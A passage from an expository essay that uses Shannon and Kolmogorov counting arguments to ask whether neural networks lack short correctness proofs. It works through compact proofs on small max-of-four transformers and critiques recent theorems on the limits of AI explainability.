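# Why most functions have no certificate shorter than their truth table, and what this implies for neural networks

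## Truth tables, networks and certificates

A truth table lists a function's output for every possible input. If the function takes n bits, the table has 2^n rows. Claude Shannon and, in another form, Andrei Kolmogorov used a counting argument to show that almost no function has a description much shorter than its truth table.

A neural network computes a function using a fixed arrangement of arithmetic and a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training adjusts. One run of the network on one input is a forward pass. People who want assurance about a network would like a proof that covers every input it might receive, including the ones nobody tried. Most functions have no short description, but it is harder than it looks to determine whether this means that most networks have no short proofs either, and that guaranteeing a network's behavior takes about as much computation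 as running it on every input. This is partly because informal discussion confuses several different objects, and several different lengths, with one another.

### A function of three bits

Majority and parity on three bits are small enough to write out in full. Majority returns 1 when at least two of the bits are 1, and parity returns 1 when the number of 1s is odd.

| Input | Majority | Parity |
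|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

The output column of the truth table for three-input majority, read from top to bottom, is the string 00010111. Once the order of the inputs is fixed, those 8 bits completely specify the function, but they don't describe how to compute it.

A circuit is a recipe for computing a function from logical operations. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, in its chapter *Defining computation* (2019), builds the majority function on three bits from five operations: an AND for each of the three pairs of bits, and two ORs that join the results. One function can have many circuits. For instance, "a AND (b OR c)" uses two operations and "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" uses three, but their truth tables agree in all eight rows. A neural network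 is also a recipe for computing a function. Two networks with quite different weights can compute the same function, and a statement about that function may be easy to prove from one set of weights and hard to prove from the other.

A claim here is a definite statement about a function or a network, such as "this five-operation circuit computes majority". The most direct way to prove this example is to run the circuit on all eight inputs and compare each result with the truth table. The record of those runs, 40 operations in all, is a brute-force proof.

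The textbook proves the equality of the two formulas above by checking the eight cases in this way, and then proves it again without them. In the second proof, zero stands for false and any positive whole number for true. OR then behaves like addition and AND like multiplication, so the equality reduces to the school rule a(b + c) = ab + ac. This proof saves no work at three bits, where it is arguably longer, but it does as the number of bits grows.

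A block of four operations computes the parity of two bits, and a chain of 39 such blocks computes the parity of 40 bits in 156 operations. The truth table has about 1.1 trillion rows, but verifying the circuit doesn't require checking them. It is enough to test the block on its four possible inputs, confirm that the 39 copies are chained correctly, and apply induction. The work is roughly proportional to the size of the circuit.

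### Certificates and checkers

A certificate is a string that lets a checker confirm a claim, even if the string comes from an untrusted source. The checker is a fixed procedure that takes the claim and the certificate as input and accepts only if the claim is true. Some checkers make random choices and may err with a small stated probability.

Engineers already use this arrangement for neural networks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property, and most verifiers are complicated and tuned for speed. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, proving the verifier itself correct is commonly intractable, so the verifier issues a certificate with its answer and a much simpler program, the checker, checks it. Users then need to trust only the checker, although the one inside Marabou, one of these verifiers, uses floating-point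 numbers and is therefore subject to rounding errors.

When the property fails, the verifier usually returns an input that violates it, and a single forward pass confirms this counterexample. So a false claim about all inputs has a very short refutation, however large the truth table is. True claims are harder to certify because no single input can prove them.

### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Each of these has one layer and one attention head, the component that combines information from different positions in the input.

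A forward pass replaces each of the four numbers with a list of 32 values and adds another 32 values that mark its position. The attention head compares the last position with all four and forms a weighted mix of them. A final matrix turns this mix and the last position's values into 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

The parameter count follows from these dimensions:

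- 64 × 32 = 2,048 for the lists that represent the numbers
- 4 × 32 = 128 for the positions
- 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 for the four matrices of the attention head
- 32 × 64 = 2,048 for the final matrix

That makes 8,320 parameters. At 32 bits each they take up 266,240 bits.

The truth table is about 380 times longer than the network that computes the function. It has an entry for each of the 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and each entry takes 6 bits, for a total of 100,663,296 bits.

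Strictly, the weights specify the function only together with a program that runs them. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* covers the circuit version of this in the chapter *Code as data, data as code*, which constructs a single evaluator that can run any other circuit from a written description. The corresponding program for the transformers is short and the same for all 151 networks, so leaving it out of the count changes little.

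The maximum, which has a one-line description, is easy to confuse with the function the trained network actually computes. Training used 384,000 random sequences, fewer than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs on average. The remaining 0.08% amounts to some 13,400 wrong rows in the truth table. One could describe the network's function as the maximum with a list of exceptions. Written out plainly, each exception needs 24 bits for the input and 6 for the output, so the list takes about 400,000 bits, which is more than the weights take up.

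A typical one of these networks therefore fails to output the largest number on at least one input. Gross and colleagues instead prove that the network answers correctly on at least a fraction b of all inputs. This is trivial if b is zero, and the brute-force proof establishes it if b is the network's exact accuracy. Values in between give weaker claims that might take less computation to prove.

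Gross and colleagues could feasibly run the brute-force proof on inputs of at most four numbers, because each further number multiplies the rows of the table by 64, while adding 32 parameters to the network. With twenty numbers and the same width, the network has 8,832 parameters, 6% more than with four, and the table has 2^120 rows.

### Bits to describe, bits to certify, steps to check

Description length is the number of bits needed to reproduce a function from nothing. For the largest-of-four network, it is at most 266,240 bits plus the length of the short program, though a shorter description of the same function may exist. The counting argument applies only to description length.

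The recipient of a certificate already has the network, so the certificate doesn't have to repeat the weights and can be far shorter than any description of the function. One such certificate is the instruction "Run the network on every input and count the correct answers." It is 61 characters long, under 500 bits, and a checker that follows it learns the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues state the formal version as a theorem, that the brute-force count is a valid lower bound on accuracy, and prove it in a line, since the two sides are equal by definition.

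All the work is in following the instruction, and we measure it by the number of steps the checker takes. With N inputs and P parameters, and counting roughly one step per parameter in each forward pass, brute force takes N × P steps, here about 1.4 × 10^11. This count is crude, since Gross and colleagues estimate about 2^47 floating-point operations, a thousand times more. N × P is therefore useful for comparing orders of growth but predicts running times poorly.

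Now suppose the supplier sends a written record of the whole run instead of the 500-bit instruction. At 32 bits for each of the 1.4 × 10^11 steps, the record takes about 4.5 trillion bits, more than 40,000 times the length of the truth table. The two certificates support the same claim and take about the same work to check, since the checker must go through every step either way. Sending the truth table, at 100.7 million bits, does not reduce the work either. Someone must still confirm that the network produces those outputs, and the obvious way is to run it on every input.

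The length of a proof means little without a limit on how many steps the checker can take. With no limit, every true claim about a network with finitely many inputs has a one-line certificate.

Researchers who work on proofs about whole networks deal with this by measuring a proof's length in computational steps. In Gross and colleagues' scheme, a proof consists of a general argument, valid for any weights, that a certain calculation always yields a lower bound on accuracy, and a trace of that calculation on the given weights. They count only the trace, because the parameters alone are much longer than any reasonable general argument. They also require a proof system in which checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof; if a system does not meet that condition, they count the trace of the checking instead. Under these rules, the one-line instruction is measured by the steps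 needed to carry it out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of how networks work, interprets the method the same way, measuring a proof's simplicity by its computational efficiency. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the method to a dataset instead of all possible inputs. Running the model on every datapoint and recording the computation gives a perfect bound but requires the maximum amount of computation.

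The verifier literature measures certificate size and checking time separately. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unused lemmas from certificates, and its best algorithm cut their size by 37% to 82% on average and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. Both fall together, as expected when a checker has to process every lemma. The brute-force instruction, however, is very short but takes a huge number of steps to carry out.

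How much checking a claim needs also depends on what it asserts. A randomised checker could estimate the network's average accuracy by running it on 10,000 inputs drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, the chance that the share of correct answers in the sample differs from the true accuracy by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand, whether the table has 16 million rows or 2^120. Sampling takes so little computation that a proof of average accuracy is worth the extra work only if it removes the remaining doubt or gives a tighter figure. For a claim about every input, sampling is nearly useless. If one row of the largest-of-four table were wrong, a sample of 10,000 would include it about once in 1,700 attempts.

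Certification is hard when a checker that cannot run N forward passes must verify a true claim about all the inputs, or a bound on accuracy that must hold with certainty. The certificate must then replace the runs the checker skips. For the 40-bit parity circuit, a few lines and one pass over the circuit were enough. For the largest-of-four network, Gross and colleagues found proofs that required far less computation than brute force, though they gave weaker bounds. Neither case rules out networks for which every certificate that lets the checker skip those runs is enormous. When must a certificate be as long as the truth table, and when does it only need to be as long as the network?

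## Why most functions have no short description

The counting argument about description length uses no facts about computation, only the fact that long strings of bits far outnumber short ones.

### Counting strings

A function that returns one bit on each of N inputs has a truth table of N bits, and there are 2^N such tables. A description of the function is a string from which a fixed decoding procedure recovers the truth table. Any such procedure turns each description into at most one table, so different functions need different descriptions.

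There aren't enough short descriptions to go round. The number of strings shorter than N − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(N−c−1) = 2^(N−c) − 1

and dividing by 2^N gives less than 1/2^c. So fewer than one truth table in 2^c has a description that saves more than c bits.

For the three-bit functions, N is 8. Only 31 strings are shorter than 5 bits, so at most 31 of the 256 functions have a description that saves more than 3 bits. Whoever designs the decoding procedure can give majority and parity descriptions this short, but then at most 29 of the other 254 functions can have one.

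The truth table of a function with 20 input bits has 1,048,576 entries and takes up 128 kilobytes. Fewer than one such function in 1,024 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table, and fewer than one in 2^524,288 has a description less than half as long.

The proof also works for objects other than truth tables. Li and Vitányi (2008) prove in *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* that in any finite set of m members, fewer than one in 2^c has a description shorter than log2(m) − c bits. The same bound holds if the decoder can consult a second string, such as an encyclopaedia or the program that runs a neural network, as long as nobody chooses that string with the particular function in mind.

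Each largest-of-four transformer has a truth table of 100,663,296 bits, but its weights take up only 266,240 bits. Adding 40 kilobytes for the program that runs it still gives a description over 100 million bits shorter than the table. Among all functions with the same possible inputs and outputs, fewer than one in 2^100,000,000 has a description that short.

### The choice of programming language

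Kolmogorov took the decoding procedure to be a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. For a function, this can mean the shortest program that prints its truth table or the shortest program that computes its output from its input. Adding a few lines and the value of n converts either program into the other, so the two lengths are nearly equal.

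This definition depends little on the choice of programming language. Li and Vitányi explain why, using LISP and FORTRAN. Putting a FORTRAN interpreter written in LISP in front of any FORTRAN program gives a LISP program with the same output. So the LISP complexity of a string exceeds its FORTRAN complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in FORTRAN gives the corresponding bound in the other direction. The length of each interpreter doesn't depend on the string.

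The size of this constant matters for short strings. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick one language non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would mean something in practice (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). Real interpreters can be bigger than that. A 10-kilobyte interpreter would be about 8% of the length of a 20-bit function's truth table but some 10,000 times the length of a three-bit function's, so it is pointless to talk about "the" Kolmogorov complexity of three-input majority.

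One could design a language in which the empty program prints a chosen million-bit table. Li and Vitányi answer that the description of such a language has to contain the table, so this only moves the bits from the program into the language's description. The counting argument also still holds, because the new language has no more short programs than the old one.

Complexity also has an upper limit, because a program can always contain the table and print it. On the small reference machine that Li and Vitányi construct, such a program is at most 8 bits longer than the table. All but one in 1,024 of the 20-bit functions therefore have a complexity between 1,048,566 and 1,048,584 bits. The counting argument doesn't identify these functions, and there is in general no way to prove that a particular long string is incompressible.

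### Counting circuits

Shannon got his version from an engineering problem. *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) is about finding a circuit, preferably the best one, that behaves in a given way. Shannon asked how large the circuit has to be in the worst case, and found that most functions need one about that large.

A circuit is made of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. There are 16 possible two-input operations, so 4 bits are enough to specify which one a gate performs. In a circuit with n inputs and s gates, each of a gate's two inputs comes from one of n + s sources, which takes log2(n + s) bits to specify. The obvious description therefore uses about 4 + 2 log2(n + s) bits per gate.

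That is nearly twice as long as necessary, because the gates can be numbered in any order, which gives the same circuit s! descriptions. Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, corrects for this by dividing the number of descriptions by s!, which removes roughly one of the two log2(s) terms per gate.

Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, get the same saving from a better description. They translate the circuit into instructions for a machine that keeps its intermediate results in a stack. A "push" instruction puts an input or an earlier result on top of the stack. An operation removes the top two bits and puts back one. Since the stack starts empty and ends with a single bit, there must be exactly one more push than there are operations, so s gates need s operations and s + 1 pushes. Only the pushes contain an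 address. The whole program takes at most

(s + 1) × (7 + log2(n + s)) bits.

By the count in the first part of this section, most functions need a program of about 2^n bits or more. A circuit of s gates can be written as a program of about s × log2(s) bits. If s is 2^n/n, then log2(s) is n − log2(n), and the program's length is close to 2^n bits. If s is much smaller, there are too few programs to cover most functions. Almost every function of n bits therefore needs about 2^n/n gates.

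At n = 20, 2^n/n is 52,429. By Frandsen and Miltersen's formula, a circuit with about 46,600 gates takes 1,048,576 bits to describe, as many as the truth table. A circuit with 46,500 gates takes about 2,000 bits fewer, so fewer than one 20-bit function in about 2^2,000 has a circuit of that size or smaller. Rao's *Tight Bounds for Circuits and Counting Arguments* (2018) shows with a cruder count that circuits with 2^n/4n gates, about 13,100 here, can compute at most one function in 2^262,144.

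Shannon also proved that four times 2^n/n gates are always enough when n is large. Oleg Lupanov later removed the factor of four with a construction that works for every function. It splits the input into two groups of bits and lays out the truth table as a grid, with a row for each setting of one group and a column for each setting of the other. It then cuts the grid into horizontal strips a few rows high. Within a strip, each column has one of a small number of patterns, and the circuit handles columns with the same pattern together.

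With Frandsen and Miltersen's settings at n = 20, the grid has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, divided into 64 strips of 8 rows each. Each column within a strip has one of 256 possible bit patterns. To compute an output, the circuit finds which pattern the input's column has in each strip and reads off the bit in the input's row. Most of the circuit's roughly 185,000 gates are used to recognise the patterns, at about one gate for every 8 entries of the table.

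That is four times the lower bound, so Shannon's and Lupanov's bounds are not close at 20 bits, though the ratio between them shrinks as n grows. *A tighter lower bound on the circuit size of the hardest Boolean functions* (Yamamoto, 2011) raised the lower bound slightly. The hardest function is now known to need 2^n/n gates times a factor between 1 + 2 log2(n)/n and 1 + 3 log2(n)/n, apart from terms of order 1/n.

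A circuit of 2^n/n gates has fewer parts than the truth table by a factor of n, but it takes about as many bits to write down, because a table entry is one bit and a gate in a large circuit takes about n bits. In Frandsen and Miltersen's code, a 46,600-gate circuit on 20 inputs takes about 22.5 bits per gate, which adds up to the full length of the table. Lupanov's 185,000-gate circuit takes about 4.5 million bits, more than four times the length of the table it computes. By contrast, the chain of 156 operations for the parity of 40 bits takes about 2,300 bits in the same code, against 1.1 trillion for the table, because parity has a pattern that the circuit can repeat.

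The gate count also depends on the kind of gate. *Boolean Circuits*, course notes from the University of Waterloo, covers circuits whose gates can take any number of inputs. For these circuits, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 2^(n/2)/4 gates, which is 256 for n = 20. Specifying the inputs of a single gate can take more than 500 bits in such a circuit, so the circuit can hold the same information with far fewer gates.

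### Counting neural networks

The simplest artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. It can compute majority on three bits, with all three weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 2, but no choice of weights and threshold lets it compute parity.

In *Neuronal Capacity*, Baldi and Vershynin (2018) define the capacity of a neuron or network as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute as its weights vary. For one threshold neuron with n inputs, the capacity is at most n², and it approaches n² as n grows. A neuron with 20 inputs can therefore compute at most 2^400 of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions. This limit holds even though the weights can be any real numbers. The weights define a flat boundary between the inputs with output 1 and those with output 0, and Baldi and Vershynin explain that about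 n inputs close to the boundary, at n bits each, determine the function.

So each weight contributes about n useful bits on average. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the capacity falls from about n² to about n.

Modern networks mostly use neurons other than threshold neurons. A common type is the ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. To compare it with a threshold neuron, Baldi and Vershynin put a threshold on its output. They find a capacity of about n² + n − 1, so a single ReLU neuron is hardly more powerful than a threshold neuron.

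The capacity of a network is at most the sum of the capacities of its neurons. Baldi and Vershynin find that the capacity of a network with n inputs, one layer of M threshold neurons and a single output neuron grows in proportion to M × n². For the network to be able to compute any function of its inputs, its capacity must be 2^n, so M has to be around 2^n/n², up to a constant factor. Each of those neurons has n weights, so the network has about 2^n/n weights in total, which matches the number of gates in Shannon's bound.

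Networks of ReLU neurons seem to break this bound. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) proves that they can compute any function of n bits with a number of neurons proportional to 2^(n/2), even if each neuron has only a few inputs. A threshold neuron reduces its sum to one bit, but a ReLU neuron passes on the sum with all its digits. One number can therefore carry a large piece of the truth table through the network.

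At n = 20, the construction cuts the table into 1,024 rows of 1,024 bits and uses each row as a weight by writing it as one large whole number. The first ten input bits select a row. The network goes through the rows one at a time, adding the row's number to a running total if the row is selected and zero otherwise. It then finds the binary digits of the total, starting from the highest. If the total is at least 2^1,023, the first digit is 1 and the network subtracts 2^1,023. It repeats this with 2^1,022 and each lower power of 2, then outputs the digit whose position matches the last ten input bits. There are about 2,000 steps, and each takes a small fixed number of neurons.

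The 1,024 weights have 1,024 bits each, or 1,048,576 bits in total, which is exactly the length of the truth table. He and Papakonstantinou conclude that the size of a network should include the precision of its weights. They show that for large n, some function needs weights totalling more than 2^(n−1)/n bits. This bound is less than 2^n because it doesn't count the wiring, and a network with very simple weights can hold most of its information in the pattern of connections between its neurons.

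They don't know of any training method that exploits precision in this way. In practice, computers limit precision by storing each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. If the network's layout is fixed in advance, P parameters of 32 bits have 2^(32P) possible settings. The network can therefore compute at most that many different functions, and fewer if several settings compute the same one. So it needs at least 32,768 such parameters to be able to compute every 20-bit function.

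The bits come out the same in each case, although the number of parts varies a great deal:

| Way to specify a typical 20-bit function | Parts | Bits per part |
|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 1,048,576 entries | 1 |
| Circuit of two-input gates | at least about 46,600 gates | about 22.5 |
| Network with a fixed layout and 32-bit weights | at least 32,768 weights | 32 |
| ReLU network with packed weights | 1,024 large weights | 1,024 |

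Abu-Mostafa's *Connectivity versus Entropy* (1988) is an early use of this kind of counting in learning, and gives a lower bound on the number of connections each neuron needs. In his model, an environment is a random set of h patterns, and its entropy is log2(h). A neuron has access only to its own bit of each pattern and the bits of the neurons connected to it, a total of K bits. If h is 2^(K+10), every combination of those K bits occurs about 1,000 times in almost every environment. The neuron then receives the combinations in about the same proportions whichever environment it is in, so it can't learn anything about that environment. K therefore has to be at least about as large as the entropy. Abu-Mostafa points out that this holds only for local learning rules, where a neuron gets no information from further away. The usual methods for training networks aren't local in this sense.

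### Allowing errors

So far, we have required the description to reproduce every row of the table. Trained networks make mistakes, so we also want to know how much shorter a description can be if it may get a fraction e of the rows wrong.

One description now serves for many functions, namely all those that differ from the decoded table in at most eN rows. To count them, imagine N tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability e, where e is less than one half. Heads marks a row in which the two tables differ. A particular sequence with k heads has probability e^k × (1−e)^(N−k), which gets smaller as k rises. So every sequence with at most eN heads has a probability of at least

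e^(eN) × (1−e)^((1−e)N) = 2^(−H(e)N)

where

H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1−e) log2(1−e)

is the binary entropy of e. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(H(e)N) such sequences, and one description covers at most that many tables.

Fewer than 2^L descriptions are shorter than L bits, and they cover fewer than 2^(L + H(e)N) of the 2^N tables. If L is (1 − H(e))N − c, they cover less than one table in 2^c. Nearly every function therefore needs a description of about (1 − H(e))N bits, even with the errors allowed.

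For e = 0.01, H(e) is about 0.081, so a description that gets 99% of the rows right needs about 92% as many bits as the full table, or some 964,000 bits for a 20-bit function. For e = 0.11, H(e) is almost exactly one half, so a description that is wrong on one row in nine still needs about half as many bits as the table. A network with a fixed layout and 32-bit weights would need at least 30,100 parameters in the first case and 16,400 in the second.

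Allowing errors shortens the description because some rows of the table can be left out. A simple scheme is to store 78% of the table and answer 0 on the remaining rows. For a random function, about half of those answers are wrong, which gives 11% errors. Better codes spread the errors over the whole table and get close to the bound, which is 50% of the table's length. For 1% errors, the simple scheme stores 98% of the table, while the bound is 92%. At e = 0.5 the bound falls to zero, since a function that always returns 0 is right about half the time.

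The same entropy formula gives the number of bits needed to correct a nearly correct description. For the largest-of-four transformers, a plain list of the exceptions takes about 400,000 bits. It is shorter to pick out the set of 13,400 exceptional inputs from all possible sets of that size, which takes about N × H(0.0008), or 157,000 bits. Including the wrong outputs brings the total to about 238,000 bits. So "the maximum, with these exceptions" describes a typical one of these networks in slightly fewer bits than the 266,240 in its weights.

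### Which functions are "most functions"

In all these results, "most" means most functions when every function counts equally. Drawing a function this way is the same as tossing a fair coin for each row of its truth table. The rows are therefore independent, so someone who has seen a million rows of a 20-bit function still has only an even chance of guessing the next one.

A learning method could do no better on such a function than memorise the examples it has seen. The largest-of-four transformers were right on nearly all inputs after training on only a small fraction of them. If their task had been a function drawn uniformly from all those with the same possible inputs and outputs, any method would have been right on about one unseen input in 64. People train networks on tasks where the outputs for some inputs help predict the outputs for others, and training seems to favour simple functions,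 so the functions involved are far from a uniform sample.

A network's size is often enough to show that its function has a description shorter than its truth table, regardless of training. The version of the transformer that takes twenty numbers has about 283,000 bits of weights, while its truth table has 6 × 2^120 bits. Any setting of those weights, trained or random, is a far shorter description of the function than the table is, so Shannon's result doesn't imply that a network like this probably lacks a short description.

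A more relevant set is the functions that a given network layout can compute. If there are m of these functions, then by Li and Vitányi's version of the count, most of them have no description much shorter than log2(m) bits. For a threshold neuron with 20 inputs, log2(m) is at most 400, and for a large network it is at most the number of bits in the weights. It could be much less, because many settings of the weights may compute the same function. Here too, "most" counts each function equally, but training is not equally likely to produce each one.

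If we keep the same network but shrink the set of inputs enough, the weights also have room for a table with no pattern. At 6 bits per answer, counting shows that the largest-of-four transformers could reproduce random answers on at most about 44,000 inputs, and training may not get near that limit. On a much larger set, there is almost no random assignment of answers that they can reproduce, whatever the training method.

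## Does a missing description imply a missing proof?

The informal argument from Shannon's count to neural networks has five steps:

1. Almost no function on N inputs has a description much shorter than its N-bit truth table.
2. A network computes a function, so its function probably has no short description either.
3. A proof about what the network does on every input amounts to a description of its function.
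4. The proof is therefore about as long as the truth table.
5. Checking a proof that long takes about as much work as running the network on every input.

The opening statement is a theorem about functions in general. It doesn't carry over to networks whose weights take up far fewer bits than the truth table, such as the transformer that takes twenty numbers. Some networks are large enough to compute a function with no short description, but even for those the argument needs two more claims, that the lack of a short description rules out a short proof and that a long proof takes a lot of work to check. Whether these claims hold depends on what the recipient of the proof already has and what the proof is meant to establish.

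### A document in place of the network

Suppose a company keeps its network's weights secret and publishes a document from which anyone can work out the network's output on any input. The document describes the function, so the counting argument applies in full. For a typical function, the document has to be about as long as the truth table, or slightly shorter if it may be wrong on 1% of the inputs.

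The company could instead publish the weights and the short program that runs them. Together these are a document of this kind, so the document never has to be much longer than the network. It has to be as long as the truth table only if the weights take up at least that many bits.

The shortest document may be much shorter than the weights, because its length depends on the function and not on the network that computes it. Adding a thousand neurons that feed into nothing adds weights but doesn't change the function. If one of the largest-of-four transformers were right on every input, "output the largest number" could replace all its weights.

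### Two theorems about explaining AI

Two recent papers use this kind of reasoning to argue that complete explanations of complex AI systems can't be simple. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao (2025) treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates it. Rao measures both by Kolmogorov complexity and starts from the usual count of short programs.

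Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is that if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and a function can't be simpler than itself.

This is correct, but it compares f with its own shortest program, not with the weights. Rao reads a closely related result as ruling out a perfect explanation with a "simpler representation than the model itself". That holds only if "the model itself" means the shortest equivalent program. For a typical largest-of-four transformer, the maximum function plus a list of the inputs where the network's output differs is a perfect explanation in this sense, and it is slightly shorter than the weights. There may be far shorter ones. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for any particular network.

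Rao also has a theorem about random functions, but it is false as stated. According to the theorem, for nearly every n-bit function, every explanation with complexity up to about 2^n − n is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A counterexample is to store three quarters of the truth table and answer 0 on the remaining inputs. For a 20-bit function, this takes about 786,000 bits, well below Rao's limit of nearly 1,048,576, and gives the wrong answer on only about an eighth of the inputs.

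The mistake is near the end of the proof. Rao correctly shows that a fixed explanation has a chance of at most 2^(−0.18 × 2^n) of matching three quarters of a random table. Multiplying by the number of possible explanations then bounds the chance that any of them does. With up to 2^n − n bits, there are far too many explanations for the product to be small, so the proof only works up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits. The formula for descriptions with errors, (1 − H(e))N, gives nearly the same limit for e = 1/4, about 19% of the table. An explanation of a typical 20-bit function therefore needs about 198,000 bits to be right on three quarters of the inputs.

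The same paper's lower bound for smooth functions fails for a simpler reason. Rao states it for every function whose output changes no faster than a given rate, but that includes constant functions, which have short and perfect explanations.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, allow a system to choose its outputs at random, as language models do. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system responds to input x with output y. A completely faithful explanation for x is a text e from which a fixed program can calculate Q(y|x) for every y, to any precision. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Measured in bits, the theorem is that there is a constant c, the same for all systems, inputs and outputs, such that

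−log2 Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log2(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits any character takes up. If every input has such an explanation, the same inequality holds for the averages of these quantities under any probability distribution over inputs and outputs.

The first term is small when the system gives a high probability to the output that occurs, which is how Suzuki and Wang measure good performance. They conclude that if the environment is complex and the system performs well, no explanation of the system can be both short enough to understand and completely faithful.

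The proof turns the explanation into a program for y. Anyone who can calculate the probabilities can assign short codewords to likely outputs, which gives y a codeword of about −log2 Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together reproduce y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so.

For a single input, C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant, because a program can contain y and print it. If the answer is 1,000 characters of plain English text, the theorem's lower bound on the length of an explanation is therefore at most about 1,000 characters, apart from the constant, however many parameters the system has.

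A complex output can still have a short explanation. If the output is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, C(y|x) is about 1,000 bits. But the best possible system gives every sequence a probability of 2^−1,000, so the first term is also 1,000 bits, and "all sequences are equally likely" is a completely faithful explanation. The theorem requires a long explanation only when the system can predict an output that has no short program. Suzuki and Wang construct an extreme example, an environment that always returns the same long incompressible string.

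They also prove that the complexity of the environment's probabilities as a whole wouldn't give a useful bound. For any gap in length, however large, and any loss in performance, however small, there is an environment in which some system performs within that loss of the best possible and has an explanation shorter by that gap than any program for the environment.

Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. This gives the largest of the single-input bounds, not their sum. Treating many questions as one input gives a stronger bound. Suppose a system answers a million yes-or-no questions correctly and with near certainty, and the answers are random. Each answer alone has a complexity of at most about one bit plus a constant, so it requires almost no explanation. Together the answers have a complexity of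 about a million bits, so a faithful explanation of the whole system needs about that many. This bound grows with the amount the system has memorised, but the size of the weights still doesn't determine it.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that an open model's code and weights are together a completely faithful explanation, and reject it only because it is too long. A model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits, and they estimate that someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. To show that no much shorter equivalent exists, they would need to know that the average of C(y|x) is large enough, and they see little hope of computing it. They hypothesize that no short program can do what large models do, since text generation didn't work well before large models. The hypothesis may well be true, but the inequality doesn't prove it.

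Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. Suzuki and Wang argue that governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. But the theorems in both papers limit only documents that could replace the system, and someone who already has the network and wants to know whether a particular claim about it is true doesn't need a replacement. The theorems also leave out the time it takes to use such a document, which Suzuki and Wang list as future work.

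### An auditor who sees only outputs

An auditor who can send inputs to a network and see its outputs, but can't see its weights, has to try all N inputs to certify that the network is right on every one.

Suppose the auditor accepts the claim after trying all the inputs but one. A different network could give the same outputs on those inputs and a wrong output on the remaining one, and the auditor would then accept a false claim. A certificate from the supplier doesn't help, because the supplier can send the same certificate with either network. Choosing the inputs at random hardly helps either, because the auditor would have to try 99% of them to reduce the chance of missing a single wrong output to 1%.

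Weaker claims need proportionally fewer queries. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Jason Gross, the lead author of the work on the largest-of-four transformers, gave Filan the example of certifying 50% accuracy by running the network on half the data points. If whoever writes the proof picks inputs the network gets right, the certified accuracy rises in a straight line with the number of runs until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross uses this line as the baseline for proofs that use no understanding of the network.

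This argument does not depend on description length, although it resembles the counting argument. A function that always returns 0 has a very short description, but the auditor still needs N queries to certify that a sealed box computes it. Certifying a sealed box for the parity of 40 bits takes 1.1 trillion queries, while a checker who can see the chain of 39 blocks needs only one pass along it.

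The argument fails if the checker can read all the weights, because two networks that give different outputs on some input must also have different weights. The weights determine every output, so the checker has all the information it needs, and the only question is how much calculation it takes to use it.

### A checker with the weights

Given the weights, the function has a constant-length description, "run these weights on the input". The counting argument allowed the decoder a second string only if it was chosen without reference to the particular function. The weights don't meet this condition, because they determine the function. So counting bits gives no useful lower bound here, even if the truth table is completely random.

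A proof can establish a property of a network's function without identifying the function. Take the claim that a network with 20-bit inputs agrees with some reference function on at least 95% of them. By the entropy formula, about 2^300,000 functions satisfy this. A proof only has to show that the network computes one of these, so it doesn't have to contain a description of the network's function. The relevant quantity is then how much computation checking takes.

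Gross told Filan that his proofs compress the trace of running the network on every data point. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, often think of an explanation as a compressed version of the network itself. Filan objected that the proofs about the largest-of-four transformers treat a large matrix as if it were a much simpler one, which looks like compressing the network.

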